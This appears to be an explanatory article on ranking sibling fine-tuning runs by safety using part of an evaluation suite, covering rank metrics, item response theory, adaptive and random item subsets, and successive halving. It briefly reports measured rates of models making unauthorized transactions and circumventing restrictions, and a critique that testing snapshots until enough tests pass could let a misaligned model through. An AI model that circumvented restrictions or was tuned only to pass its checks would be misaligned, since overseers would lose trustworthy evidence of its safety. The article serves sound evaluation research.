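# Ranking training runs by safety on part of an evaluation suite

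## What it means to rank training runs on part of a safety suite

Developers of language models often fine-tune an existing model many times, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data and varying the data and settings each time. This produces many candidate models that behave slightly differently, and the developer wants to know, among other things, which is safest. Thorough safety testing costs too much to repeat on every candidate, so a developer can run a cheap part of the tests on all of them, rank them by the results, and test only the leaders in full. Whether the ranking can be trusted depends both on what the cheap part leaves out and on how much the candidates really differ in safety.

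### Configurations, runs and suites

A configuration is one choice of training data, training method and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the training algorithm does not adjust itself, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) or the number of passes over the data. A training run is one execution of a configuration with one random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Each run yields one model, and rerunning the same configuration with another seed yields a slightly different one. Sibling runs start from the same base model and differ only in configuration or seed.

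Each setting a developer varies multiplies the number of runs. Four data mixtures, three learning rates and three training lengths make 36 configurations, and training each with three seeds gives 108 models to compare. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for choosing such settings, describes a text classifier with seven hyperparameters. Five of them take only a few values each but allow 72 combinations, and the other two can take any value in a range. After tuning, logistic regression, a very simple classifier, reached 91.56 percent accuracy, against 91.58 percent for one type of neural network. AI agents such as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers can add more runs, since they now propose and run training experiments themselves.

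No formula predicts from the settings how a model will turn out. Franceschi and colleagues write the problem as f(λ) = M(A(λ)), where λ is the configuration, A the training algorithm and M the measurement of the trained model. Learning f at a single λ requires a full run of A, and because training involves chance, a second run at the same λ can give a different result. Their introduction focuses on the computation needed for A, but with language models M can also take a lot. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that one pass of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, through OpenCompass, a collection of more than 60 tests, often takes about 1,000 GPU hours. At that rate, evaluating 108 sibling runs would take more than 100,000 GPU hours.

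Safety testing does not obviously take less computation than OpenCompass's tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding. Here, an evaluation suite means all the tests a developer would run with an unlimited budget. Each test consists of items, and an item is one prompt or scenario with its scoring rule. Some items are single harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, and others are long simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model offered with two levels of safeguards. Its broadest test of character is a behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator probes the model in simulated scenarios and an AI judge scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions per model, and a single session can contain dozens of conversations. Auditing 108 runs in the same way would take about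 440,000 sessions.

### Screening everything, retesting the best

The developer first scores every training run with a proxy evaluation, meaning any measurement that takes fewer resources than the full suite, and ranks the runs. The developer then runs the full suite on the best few and chooses among them using those results. Suppose there are 100 runs, the proxy takes 5 percent of the resources of the full suite, and five runs advance. Screening uses the equivalent of five full evaluations and retesting uses five more, for a total of ten instead of the 100 needed to test every run on the full suite. Repeating the cut several times with a growing budget per run is known as successive halving.

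If ranking on part of the suite eliminates the best run in the first stage, that run never gets the full suite, so later testing can't correct the mistake. A safety score also isn't enough on its own, since a model that refuses everything would top any ranking based on refusals. Developers therefore add a gate, such as a pass-or-fail capability check, or count over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) alongside harmful compliance.

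The developer can reduce first-stage testing in several ways, such as keeping every test but using fewer items from each. On HellaSwag, a 10,000-item benchmark of common sense, Wang and colleagues searched for a good subset and found one 25 times smaller that kept every model within 5 percent of its place in the full ranking. They ranked different models on a capability test, which is easier than ranking sibling runs on a safety test.

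Another way is to drop whole evaluations. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, has a "Lite" version with 24 of its more than 200 tasks. *Metritocracy*, by Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, notes that people who build such subsets want them to be "representative" but rarely define the word, and it offers definitions. Under one definition, the share of evaluations that place a candidate in the top r must be nearly the same in the subset as in the full suite, for every candidate and every r. With a tolerance of 4 points, a run that comes first on 20 of 100 evaluations must come first on between 16 and 24 percent of the subset. The paper proves that log(2m)/ε² evaluations always suffice for m candidates and a tolerance ε. For 100 runs and a tolerance of 10 points that is about 530, more than twice the size of BIG-bench, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer with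 an ordinary suite. It covers the worst case, though, and the subsets the paper's methods picked from real data compared favourably with the ones in use.

The developer can also do less training by stopping each run early and judging the partly trained model. In racing, a form of this that Franceschi and colleagues trace to work from 1994, candidates run side by side, and the experimenter replaces a candidate with a new one as soon as there is enough statistical evidence against it. Here the risk is that safety behaviour might have changed if training had continued.

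Finally, a developer can replace a measurement with a different one that takes fewer resources. In Anthropic's main audit, the model can use real tools on isolated computers. A smaller set of about 720 scenarios consists only of conversation, and the investigator makes up the tool results. Anthropic used the smaller set to compare safeguards, not to screen runs, but a developer might make a similar substitution for that purpose.

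### When is a subset's ranking a good one?

Researchers mostly measure how closely the proxy's ranking matches the full suite's with a rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Spearman's rho uses the difference d between a run's ranks on the full suite and on the proxy. For n runs without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

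Two other measures assess which runs are chosen, rather than the whole ranking. Top-k recall is the share of the true top k runs that the proxy also ranks in its top k. Selection regret is how much worse the chosen run does on the full suite than the best available run.

Which subset is better can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose six runs have failure rates of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 percent on the full suite, and two subsets rank them as follows.

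| Run | Failure rate on full suite | Rank on subset X | Rank on subset Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6% | 2 | 3 |
| D | 8% | 4 | 6 |
| E | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 12% | 6 | 4 |

For subset X, the squared rank differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Of the 15 pairs, 13 keep their order and two (A with B, A with C) flip, so tau is 11/15, or 0.73. Both figures look high, but a developer who relies on subset X releases run B, which fails twice as often as run A, for a regret of 2 points. Subset Y has a lower rho (0.77) and a lower tau (0.60), but a developer who relies on it releases run A, with no regret. It misorders only the three worst runs, which the developer would not have released anyway. Rank correlations miss this difference because they give a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top.

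How well subset X works depends on how many runs the developer retests. Its top-1 recall is 0, its top-2 recall is one half, and its top-3 recall is 1, so a developer who retests its top three runs will find run A, but one who retests only its top two will miss it. Regret also depends on the gaps between the runs' failure rates, which ranks don't show. If runs A and B had failed 2.0 and 2.1 percent of the time, the same misranking would have produced a regret of 0.1 percentage points.

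Published results show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of four models in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions that invited harmful mistakes. The overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 13.5 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 18.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Ranking the models by unauthorized transactions alone keeps Astra first and Terra second but swaps Sol and Luna (38.0 against 33.5 percent), for a rho of 0.8 with the overall ranking. The rate of circumventing restrictions was 0.4 percent for all three GPT-5.6 models, which leaves them tied. Astra was so far ahead that any of these measurements would have put it first, but training runs of the same recipe are likely to score much closer together.

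### How much of the order is luck

A subset can mislead because its items are unlike the rest of the suite, or simply because it is small. If a run fails each item independently with probability p, the failure rate measured on n items has a standard error of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For p = 5 percent, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points at 100 items and 0.5 at 2,000, so using twenty times as many items makes the measurement a little more than four times as precise.

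Neighbouring runs in the example above are 2 points apart, so 100 items are too few to rank them reliably. Suppose the true failure rates of runs A and B are 2 and 4 percent. On 100 items each, run B shows fewer failures than run A about one time in seven and ties with it about one time in eight. With 2,000 items, a reversal hardly ever happens. This calculation treats the two results as independent, which somewhat overstates the error for sibling runs. If they are tested on the same items, they tend to fail the same hard ones, and that shared part of the error cancels in the comparison.

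Rates can be much smaller outside purpose-built tests. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the last reply, and estimated that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. It used a significance test to separate such changes from noise. Measuring that 0.02-point increase with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 120,000 conversations per model. On a 2,000-item subset, the expected number of failures would be 1 for the old model and 1.4 for the new one.

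### Where developers do this

Developers' own documents show that repeated safety testing during training is ordinary practice. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested alignment continuously through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and reported on the final model as well as earlier "snapshots", which are versions of the model saved at various points in training. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. It may skip laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, when a model does not advance the frontier. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model of the Astra class from internal use. All this is indirect evidence for the routine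 described above, because snapshots are stages of a single run, while the routine involves choosing among dozens of sibling runs on a subset of the suite.

Testing of this kind has critics even when developers run the whole suite. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read Anthropic's earlier card for Claude 4 as describing a loop in which Anthropic runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to steer training, and continues until enough of the tests pass. nostalgebraist inferred the stopping rule, which Anthropic did not state. But if a developer followed that rule, any model it released would already have passed enough of the tests, so nostalgebraist doubted that they would prevent the release of a misaligned model.

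### Four views

Some think a few well-chosen items reproduce the ranking of the full suite, so most of the money spent on the remaining items is wasted. Others think a rough ranking is enough, provided the developer retests the runs it keeps and the best run is among them. A more pessimistic view is that subsets miss rare behaviours, because a failure that occurs once in several thousand answers usually won't appear in a small sample. A fourth view is that the more runs a developer compares on one measurement, the more the winner's score reflects luck or quirks of that measurement rather than safety.

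## The view that a few well-chosen items reproduce the full ranking

Many items in a safety benchmark are so easy that nearly every model passes them, and others are so hard that nearly every model fails them. These items barely affect a ranking. Suppose a developer tests 100 training runs on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and every run passes the same 950. Deleting those 950 changes no run's count of failures, so the remaining 50 give the same ranking for a twentieth of the computation.

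Some real benchmarks come close to dividing this neatly. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, examined 1,000 adversarial dialogues that Anthropic collected from human testers. Of 77 models, 67 responded safely more than 95 percent of the time, so most responses were safe whichever model gave them.

A developer has to know which items are useful before testing the runs, and usually learns this from models that someone has already tested in full. The case for small subsets therefore depends on whether the items that separated earlier models also separate new ones. Spagliardi and colleagues tested this on six safety benchmarks in June 2026. In August, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight, with more models, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Both groups used item response theory (IRT), a family of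 statistical models for exams. Admissions tests such as the Graduate Record Examination rely on it, according to a post by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues about their study.

### What one item contributes

Both studies use the two-parameter version of IRT, which gives the probability that a model passes an item, meaning that it responds safely:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's underlying safety, which nobody observes directly. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of passing rises around that point. Researchers estimate θ for every model, and a and b for every item, from a table of which models passed which items.

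The formula also gives the Fisher information, which measures how much a single answer helps to estimate θ. For the two-parameter model, it equals a²P(1 − P). P(1 − P) is largest when the model being tested is equally likely to pass or fail, and shrinks towards zero as either result becomes nearly certain. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a model with θ = 0, four items might compare as follows.

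| Item | a | b | Probability of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, moderately discriminating | 1 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Well matched, moderately discriminating | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Well matched, sharply discriminating | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Very hard, sharply discriminating | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Twenty-five items with a = 2 and b = 0 reduce the standard error to 0.2, which would take about 550 of the easy items. They also separate runs better. Two runs with θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25 pass the easy item 94.0 and 96.3 percent of the time, a gap of about 2 points. They pass the sharply discriminating, well-matched item 38 and 62 percent of the time, a gap of 24 points.

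Choosing items carefully helps more when items differ more in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark they studied. Because an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, a, the most discriminating items can provide about a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating. Statistical tests on all eight benchmarks rejected a simpler IRT model in which every item discriminates equally well.

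### Choosing items during the test

In adaptive testing, software chooses each item for a model based on the model's earlier answers. Spagliardi and colleagues used Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive procedure from Hofmann and colleagues' work on capability tests.

The software begins by assuming that the run is about average, with θ = 0 and a standard error of 1. It calculates how much information each available item would provide at θ = 0 and gives the run the most informative one, for instance an item with a = 2 and b = 0. If the run passes, the estimate rises to about 0.52. At that value an item with a = 2 and b = 1 provides 0.80 units of information, but one with a = 2 and b = −1 provides only 0.17, so the software gives the run the harder item next. If the run fails that item, the estimate falls to about 0.3, with a standard error of 0.63. The software repeats this process until it has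 used its budget of items.

Adaptive testing uses few items on questions whose outcome is already clear, but the software has to wait for each answer before choosing the next item, so a developer can't send all the prompts at once. As the previous section explained, part of the error cancels when sibling runs take the same test. Adaptive testing loses some of that benefit because different runs answer different items. IRT adjusts for the difficulty of the items each run received, but only as accurately as the researchers have estimated that difficulty. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, that giving models different sequences of items makes the models harder to compare and the results harder to reproduce.

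### Choosing one subset for every run

A fixed subset avoids these problems by giving every run the same items. Spagliardi and colleagues compared several ways of building one. They first dropped items on which a group of calibration models hardly differed. Each method then started from those models' recorded answers to the remaining items.

The simplest method, total Fisher information, adds up the information each item provides about every calibration model and keeps the k items with the highest totals. It can choose items that are all informative about the same models. Suppose there are two calibration models, with θ = 0 and θ = 3, and k = 2. Two identical items have a = 2 and b = 0, and a harder item has a = 1.5 and b = 3. Each of the identical items has a total of about 1.01, almost all of it about the less safe model. The harder item has a total of about 0.59, so the method picks the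 identical pair. The standard error is then 0.7 for the less safe model but about 7 for the safer one, which passes both items almost every time.

Marginal Fisher information corrects this by building the subset one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors given the items already chosen. In the example it takes the harder item and one of the identical pair, which leaves standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3. The difference matters when ranking safe runs, because a subset full of items that every safe run passes doesn't separate the best run from the third best. A variant takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty.

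Anchor points, a method from capability testing, doesn't require an IRT model. It treats two items as close if the same models tend to pass both, sorts the items into k clusters, and keeps the most central item in each. The final score is an average that weights each kept item by its cluster's share of all items, so an item that represents 400 of 1,000 items gets a weight of 0.4. Another method, DISCO, keeps the items on which the calibration models split most evenly between passing and failing. The original versions of both methods require the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. Developers of closed models often don't release those, so Spagliardi and colleagues adapted both methods to use only passes and failures.

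### Six benchmarks and ten held-out models

The June study covered six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. For each benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random, used the rest to estimate the item parameters and choose the subsets, and then measured how well each subset's ranking of the ten agreed with the full benchmark's. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives Spearman's rho at the smallest subset size they tried where adaptive testing reached 0.90. Adaptive testing never reached that level on SafetyBench, so that row shows the size at which they stopped.

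| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher | Anchor points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (prompts covering 314 kinds of risk) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (blunt harmful requests) | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
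| WMDP, biology part (hazardous knowledge) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The AIR-Bench result is the most striking, since six items stand in for 5,694. But random selection reached 0.93 there with 38 items, less than 1 percent of the benchmark. A developer would hardly notice the difference between 6 and 38 items if each were a single short prompt, but it would matter more if each were a long simulation. On Anthropic Red Team, careful selection saved many more items, because random subsets were still slightly behind adaptive testing at 260 items, a quarter of the benchmark.

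On two benchmarks, chosen items did no better than random ones. The two did equally well on HarmBench, and Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that models differ so little there that any subset works. On SafetyBench random items did better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 with more than 3,000. A likely reason for the SafetyBench result is the shortage of calibration data. The researchers held out ten of the 29 models, which left 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 items, or nearly 23,000 numbers. WMDP had just as few models, but only about a ninth as many items.

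Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most on benchmarks whose items vary most in discrimination. They measured that variation for six benchmarks, and it was a rough guide to how much adaptive testing helped. SimpleSafetyTests had the least variation, yet chosen items clearly beat random ones there.

As in the previous section's example, rho can also be high when a subset ranks the wrong model first. If a subset swapped the first of ten models with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, rho would still be 0.94. So these results support using a handful of items to decide which runs deserve a full test, but they don't show that a handful is enough to identify the winner.

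### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own set of answers from 192 models with about one billion to one trillion parameters. Their eight benchmarks had 5,067 usable items and covered harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness. In each of 20 random splits, they estimated item parameters from three quarters of the models and tested the chosen subsets of items on the remaining quarter. They compared these subsets with 100 random sets of the same size, drawn in the same proportions from each benchmark and scored in the same way, so any advantage came from the choice of items.

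They first built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each of three broad abilities that seemed to underlie the benchmarks. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in estimating the full-set result, and Spearman's rho with the full ranking.

| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rho, chosen items | Rho, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
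| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items helped a lot with truthfulness and hardly at all with contextual harm. Random subsets already ranked models well by refusal strictness, so choosing items could improve that ranking less. The researchers' post describes the errors as about 5 percent of a standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the last two columns, because errors that small relative to the spread between models should produce nearly perfect rankings. The errors are more likely in units of the score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, so 0.047 would mean about 5 percentage points.

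On some single benchmarks, adaptive testing came close to the full ranking with only about ten items. Its rankings correlated with the full ones at a rho between 0.92 and 0.94 on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful). The adaptively chosen items also estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. Using ten items instead of a full benchmark reduces the amount of testing by 97 to 99 percent.

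Adaptive testing's advantage didn't last as the tests grew. At 25 items, its errors were 4 to 21 percent lower than those of random selection. By 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing kept its lead for longer on a combined score for all eight, where it reached a rho of 0.92 with 25 items and random selection needed roughly 75 to 100 items to match it. Since 100 items are only 2 percent of the suite, both methods greatly reduce the number of items needed for screening. A developer who already has item parameters can use adaptive testing to reduce that number a few times further.

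The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues saw no benefit from choosing items, but they measured different things. The June study compared rankings of ten models at a time, and 19 of its 77 models scored above 95 percent, so many were nearly tied. The August study's main comparison with random items measured errors in the estimated score, over a wider range of models that included some very small ones.

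### Keeping the item parameters stable

Every method based on IRT relies on estimates of a and b, and data from language models is poorly suited to making them. Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers and comparatively few questions, while a safety benchmark may have hundreds or thousands of items and fewer than 200 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that statisticians designed the standard estimation methods for human testing, and that AI benchmark data often departs from those conditions.

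With so few test-takers, some estimates grow or fall without limit. Suppose that the 40 safest models in a sample all pass an item and all the others fail it. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and since a larger a makes the curve steeper, the fit keeps improving as a increases. If nearly every model passes an item, the estimate of b can fall without limit. An item may divide a small sample perfectly by chance, but an algorithm that selects for high discrimination will choose it first, which is a form of the winner's curse.

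Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how bad the problem was by splitting their models into two halves and fitting IRT to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38 percent on HarmBench. The researchers then added priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing the data, to pull extreme estimates towards ordinary ones. With priors, the items kept 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench.

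That is a large improvement, but even with priors, the items that looked best lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent advantage on different models. The parameters also describe items only relative to the models used to estimate them. A developer who uses published parameters to screen new runs should expect a smaller benefit than the published comparisons suggest.

### Why random items do so well

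Spagliardi and colleagues explain the success of random subsets on AIR-Bench by the scarcity of highly discriminating items. In their account, IRT methods use these up quickly, while larger random samples start to include them by chance. The second half of this explanation doesn't fit the numbers, because random selection caught up at about 50 items, and a random 50 out of 5,694 contains on average fewer than half an item from the best 50. It seems more likely that several dozen ordinary items are good enough, and that beyond that number both rankings are so close to the full one that neither can improve much.

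Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, offer a more general explanation. They split the error of a random subset into a part that affects all models alike and a part that is specific to each model. The shared part arises because a subset may happen to be easier or harder than the full benchmark. Its typical size, for a benchmark of N items, a subset of k items and a large number of models, is about

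c · s · √r, where c = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

Here s is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, and r is the average correlation between the results of two models. For a random subset of 50 items from a 1,000-item benchmark, with models that pass about 80 percent of the items (so s = 0.4) and a correlation of 0.3, the typical shared error is about 3 percentage points. In about one subset in twenty, all the scores shift together by more than 6 points. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error, since models built from similar data and designs tend to fail the same items.

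A shared error shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. It can still mislead a developer who compares the scores with a fixed threshold, because an unusually easy subset could let every run pass. The order of two runs depends on the errors they don't share. Under the same assumptions, the error in the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of c · s · √(2(1 − r)), or about 6.5 points in this example. Two runs that are 10 points apart are ranked correctly about 94 percent of the time, but two that are 2 points apart only 62 percent of the time. With 250 random items instead of 50, the runs that are 2 points apart are ranked correctly about 78 percent of the time.

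A small random subset can achieve a high rank correlation without reliably ordering similar models. If the models range from poor to excellent, most pairs are far apart, and almost any subset puts those pairs in the right order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used published results for hundreds of models on four capability benchmarks to measure the smallest gap between two models that a subset could detect, meaning that it put them in the right order at least 80 percent of the time. With ten items, no method they tried could detect gaps smaller than 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, or 6 points on BIG-bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. With about 250 items or more, random selection was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could detect a gap of 2 points.

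Yauney and colleagues also repeated the test with 32 instruction-tuned models of eight billion parameters each. Half of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had a smallest detectable gap of at least 5 points, so none could reliably order those pairs. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably order models less than 2 points apart, and about a fifth of the pairs were that close. Sibling runs will often be at least this similar.

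Random selection is also risky because a developer draws only one subset and may be unlucky. Ling, Zhong and colleagues found that most random subsets give small errors and a few give large ones. Their remedy, BestRand, is nearly as simple as random selection. The developer draws a large pool of items, runs a few inexpensive models on it, then draws many random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which those models' average scores come closest to their averages on the whole pool. On 44 text benchmarks, with 5 percent of the items, BestRand's average error in estimating a model's score was 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 for a random subset, 4.9 for the IRT-based tinyBenchmarks and 7.2 for anchor points. BestRand mainly targets the shared error, so it should help a developer who needs accurate scores for a gate more than one who only wants a ranking.

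### What capability benchmarks add

Researchers have worked on shortening capability tests for longer, with similar results. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reported that 100 chosen items, less than 1 percent of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole exam with an average error below 2 percent. In *metabench* (2025), Kipnis and colleagues used IRT to cut six benchmarks totaling 28,632 items to less than 3 percent of their combined size.

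Later methods estimate the full score more accurately. EssenceBench, by Wang and colleagues, whose HellaSwag result came up in the previous section, removes near-duplicate items and then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising subsets and keeps those that best predict full scores. With 100 items from MMLU, its error was 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for metabench and 2.3 for random selection. With 500 items the gap was wider, at 0.6 points against 1.0 and 1.2. Most IRT methods lose their advantage as subsets grow, so this result favours careful selection, at least when results from many models are available. *SubLIME* (Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs results from only 5 to 20 models, which it combines with measures of the items' difficulty, quality and variety to predict which subset will best preserve the full ranking. They report savings of 80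 to 99 percent across ten benchmarks.

Much of the apparent benefit of selecting items disappears in stricter comparisons. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, ranked 17 models using 100 random items from each of four capability benchmarks, and the rank correlations with the full results were between 0.95 and 0.98. The published tinyBenchmarks subsets, which have 100 selected items each, did slightly better on two benchmarks, the same on one, and worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.90 against 0.95). *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. A random sample, combined with a regression that predicted each model's results on the missing items, beat most of them. All the methods did much worse on models stronger than the ones used to build them.

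Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also found that replacing the prediction step with kernel ridge regression, a standard technique, greatly improved existing methods without changing the items they chose. Choosing items better improved the results further. The exception was when the researchers had very little data on earlier models. Safety benchmarks may not allow the same gains. On AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues found that scoring random items with IRT gave almost the same ranking as counting safe answers, although IRT is much more restrictive than the regressions that worked for capability tests.

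A developer can't take a safe subset size from the literature. Ling, Lin and colleagues conclude from their survey that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that the number of items needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If a subset can't reliably separate two models, they recommend leaving the comparison unresolved. For screening, that would mean running the full test on both models.

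### Reproducing a benchmark is not measuring safety

Every result in this section is measured against the full benchmark, which is assumed to be correct. The six benchmarks in the June study test a single response to each prompt, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave tests of AI agents for future work. They recorded each response only as safe or unsafe, so the results don't reflect how harmful it was.

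Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are optimistic about short tests and suggest using them to compare training methods and check models throughout development. But they caution that a good short test shows only that fewer items can reproduce the full benchmark's result. It doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how safely a model will behave in deployment, or that the same items will remain informative for future models. They argue that researchers need to show that a benchmark score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to measure before anyone bases an important safety claim on that score, and that safety evaluation has barely begun this work.

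## The view that a rough ranking is enough if the survivors are tested again

A developer who plans to retest the leaders needs the first test only to keep the best run among them, and can use the responses saved on the other runs to compare the survivors. This argument comes from research on hyperparameter search and multi-armed bandits. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In the version called best-arm identification, the gambler has a limited number of pulls and must then name the machine with the highest average payout, and winnings along the way don't count. In screening, each training run is a machine, and each pull is one item that the run answers and a grader scores.

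### Successive halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed two algorithms for best-arm identification. The one for a fixed budget, now known as successive halving, works as follows:

1. Split the total budget of responses equally among a number of rounds, or rungs.
2. Give every remaining run the same number of items, as many as the rung's budget allows.
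3. Rank the runs by their scores, keep the best half and drop the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one run remains.

In the more general form that Franceschi and colleagues describe, the developer keeps one in every η runs, where η is at least 2. Fewer runs share the budget at each new rung, so each run answers more items. Suppose a developer has 64 runs, keeps a quarter each time, and starts with 50 items per run.

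| Rung | Runs tested | Items per run | Responses | Standard error for a run that fails 4% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 50 | 3,200 | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 4 | 800 | 3,200 | 0.7 points |

The developer then picks the best of the last four runs. The three rungs take 9,600 responses, while testing all 64 runs on 800 items would take 51,200. If the developer reuses responses from earlier rungs in later ones, the total falls to 8,000.

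The first rung can rank the runs badly and still usually keep the best one. Suppose 64 runs have true failure rates spaced 0.4 percentage points apart, from 4.0 to 29.2 percent, and each rung uses randomly chosen items. On 50 items, the best run comes first less than one time in five (with ties broken at random) and beats the second-best run less than half the time. But a run usually needs four or fewer failures to finish among the best 16, and the best run has that few about 95 percent of the time.

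The second cut is riskier because only four runs advance and the remaining runs are closer to the best one. With 200 items per run, the developer drops the best run about one time in six. The runs that take its place mostly have failure rates of 4 to 6 percent, so the loss is typically one percentage point or less.

### Why the gaps between runs set the budget

Mathematicians have bounded the probability that halving ends with any run other than the best. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) includes a version of the bound with its constants:

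P(wrong run) ≤ 3 log₂(K) · exp(−T / (8 log₂(K) · H)), where H is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² for i ≥ 2

Here K is the number of runs, T is the total number of responses, and Δᵢ is the gap between the best run's average score and that of the i-th best. The probability of error falls exponentially as T grows, but the bound is informative only when T is several times larger than H.

Telling two runs apart takes a number of items proportional to 1/Δ². By the time the i-th best run is a serious rival to the best, halving has cut the field to roughly i runs. Testing each of them on enough items to separate the i-th best from the best takes a total proportional to i/Δᵢ². H is the largest value of i/Δᵢ², because the budget has to be enough for the rival that is hardest to separate from the best run. Testing all K runs equally takes a budget proportional to K/Δ₂², because every run gets as many items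 as it takes to separate the best two. For 64 runs, the two quantities compare as follows.

| Gaps behind the best run | H, for halving | K/Δ₂², for equal testing |
|---|---|---|
| One rival 1 point behind, the other 62 runs 10 points behind | 20,000 | 640,000 |
| Even steps of 0.4 points | 125,000 | 4,000,000 |
| All 63 rivals 1 point behind | 640,000 | 640,000 |

Halving works best when most runs are clearly bad and only a few are close to the best. If all the other runs are equally close to the best one, early cuts save nothing, and halving is somewhat worse than equal testing because of the extra logarithm in its bound.

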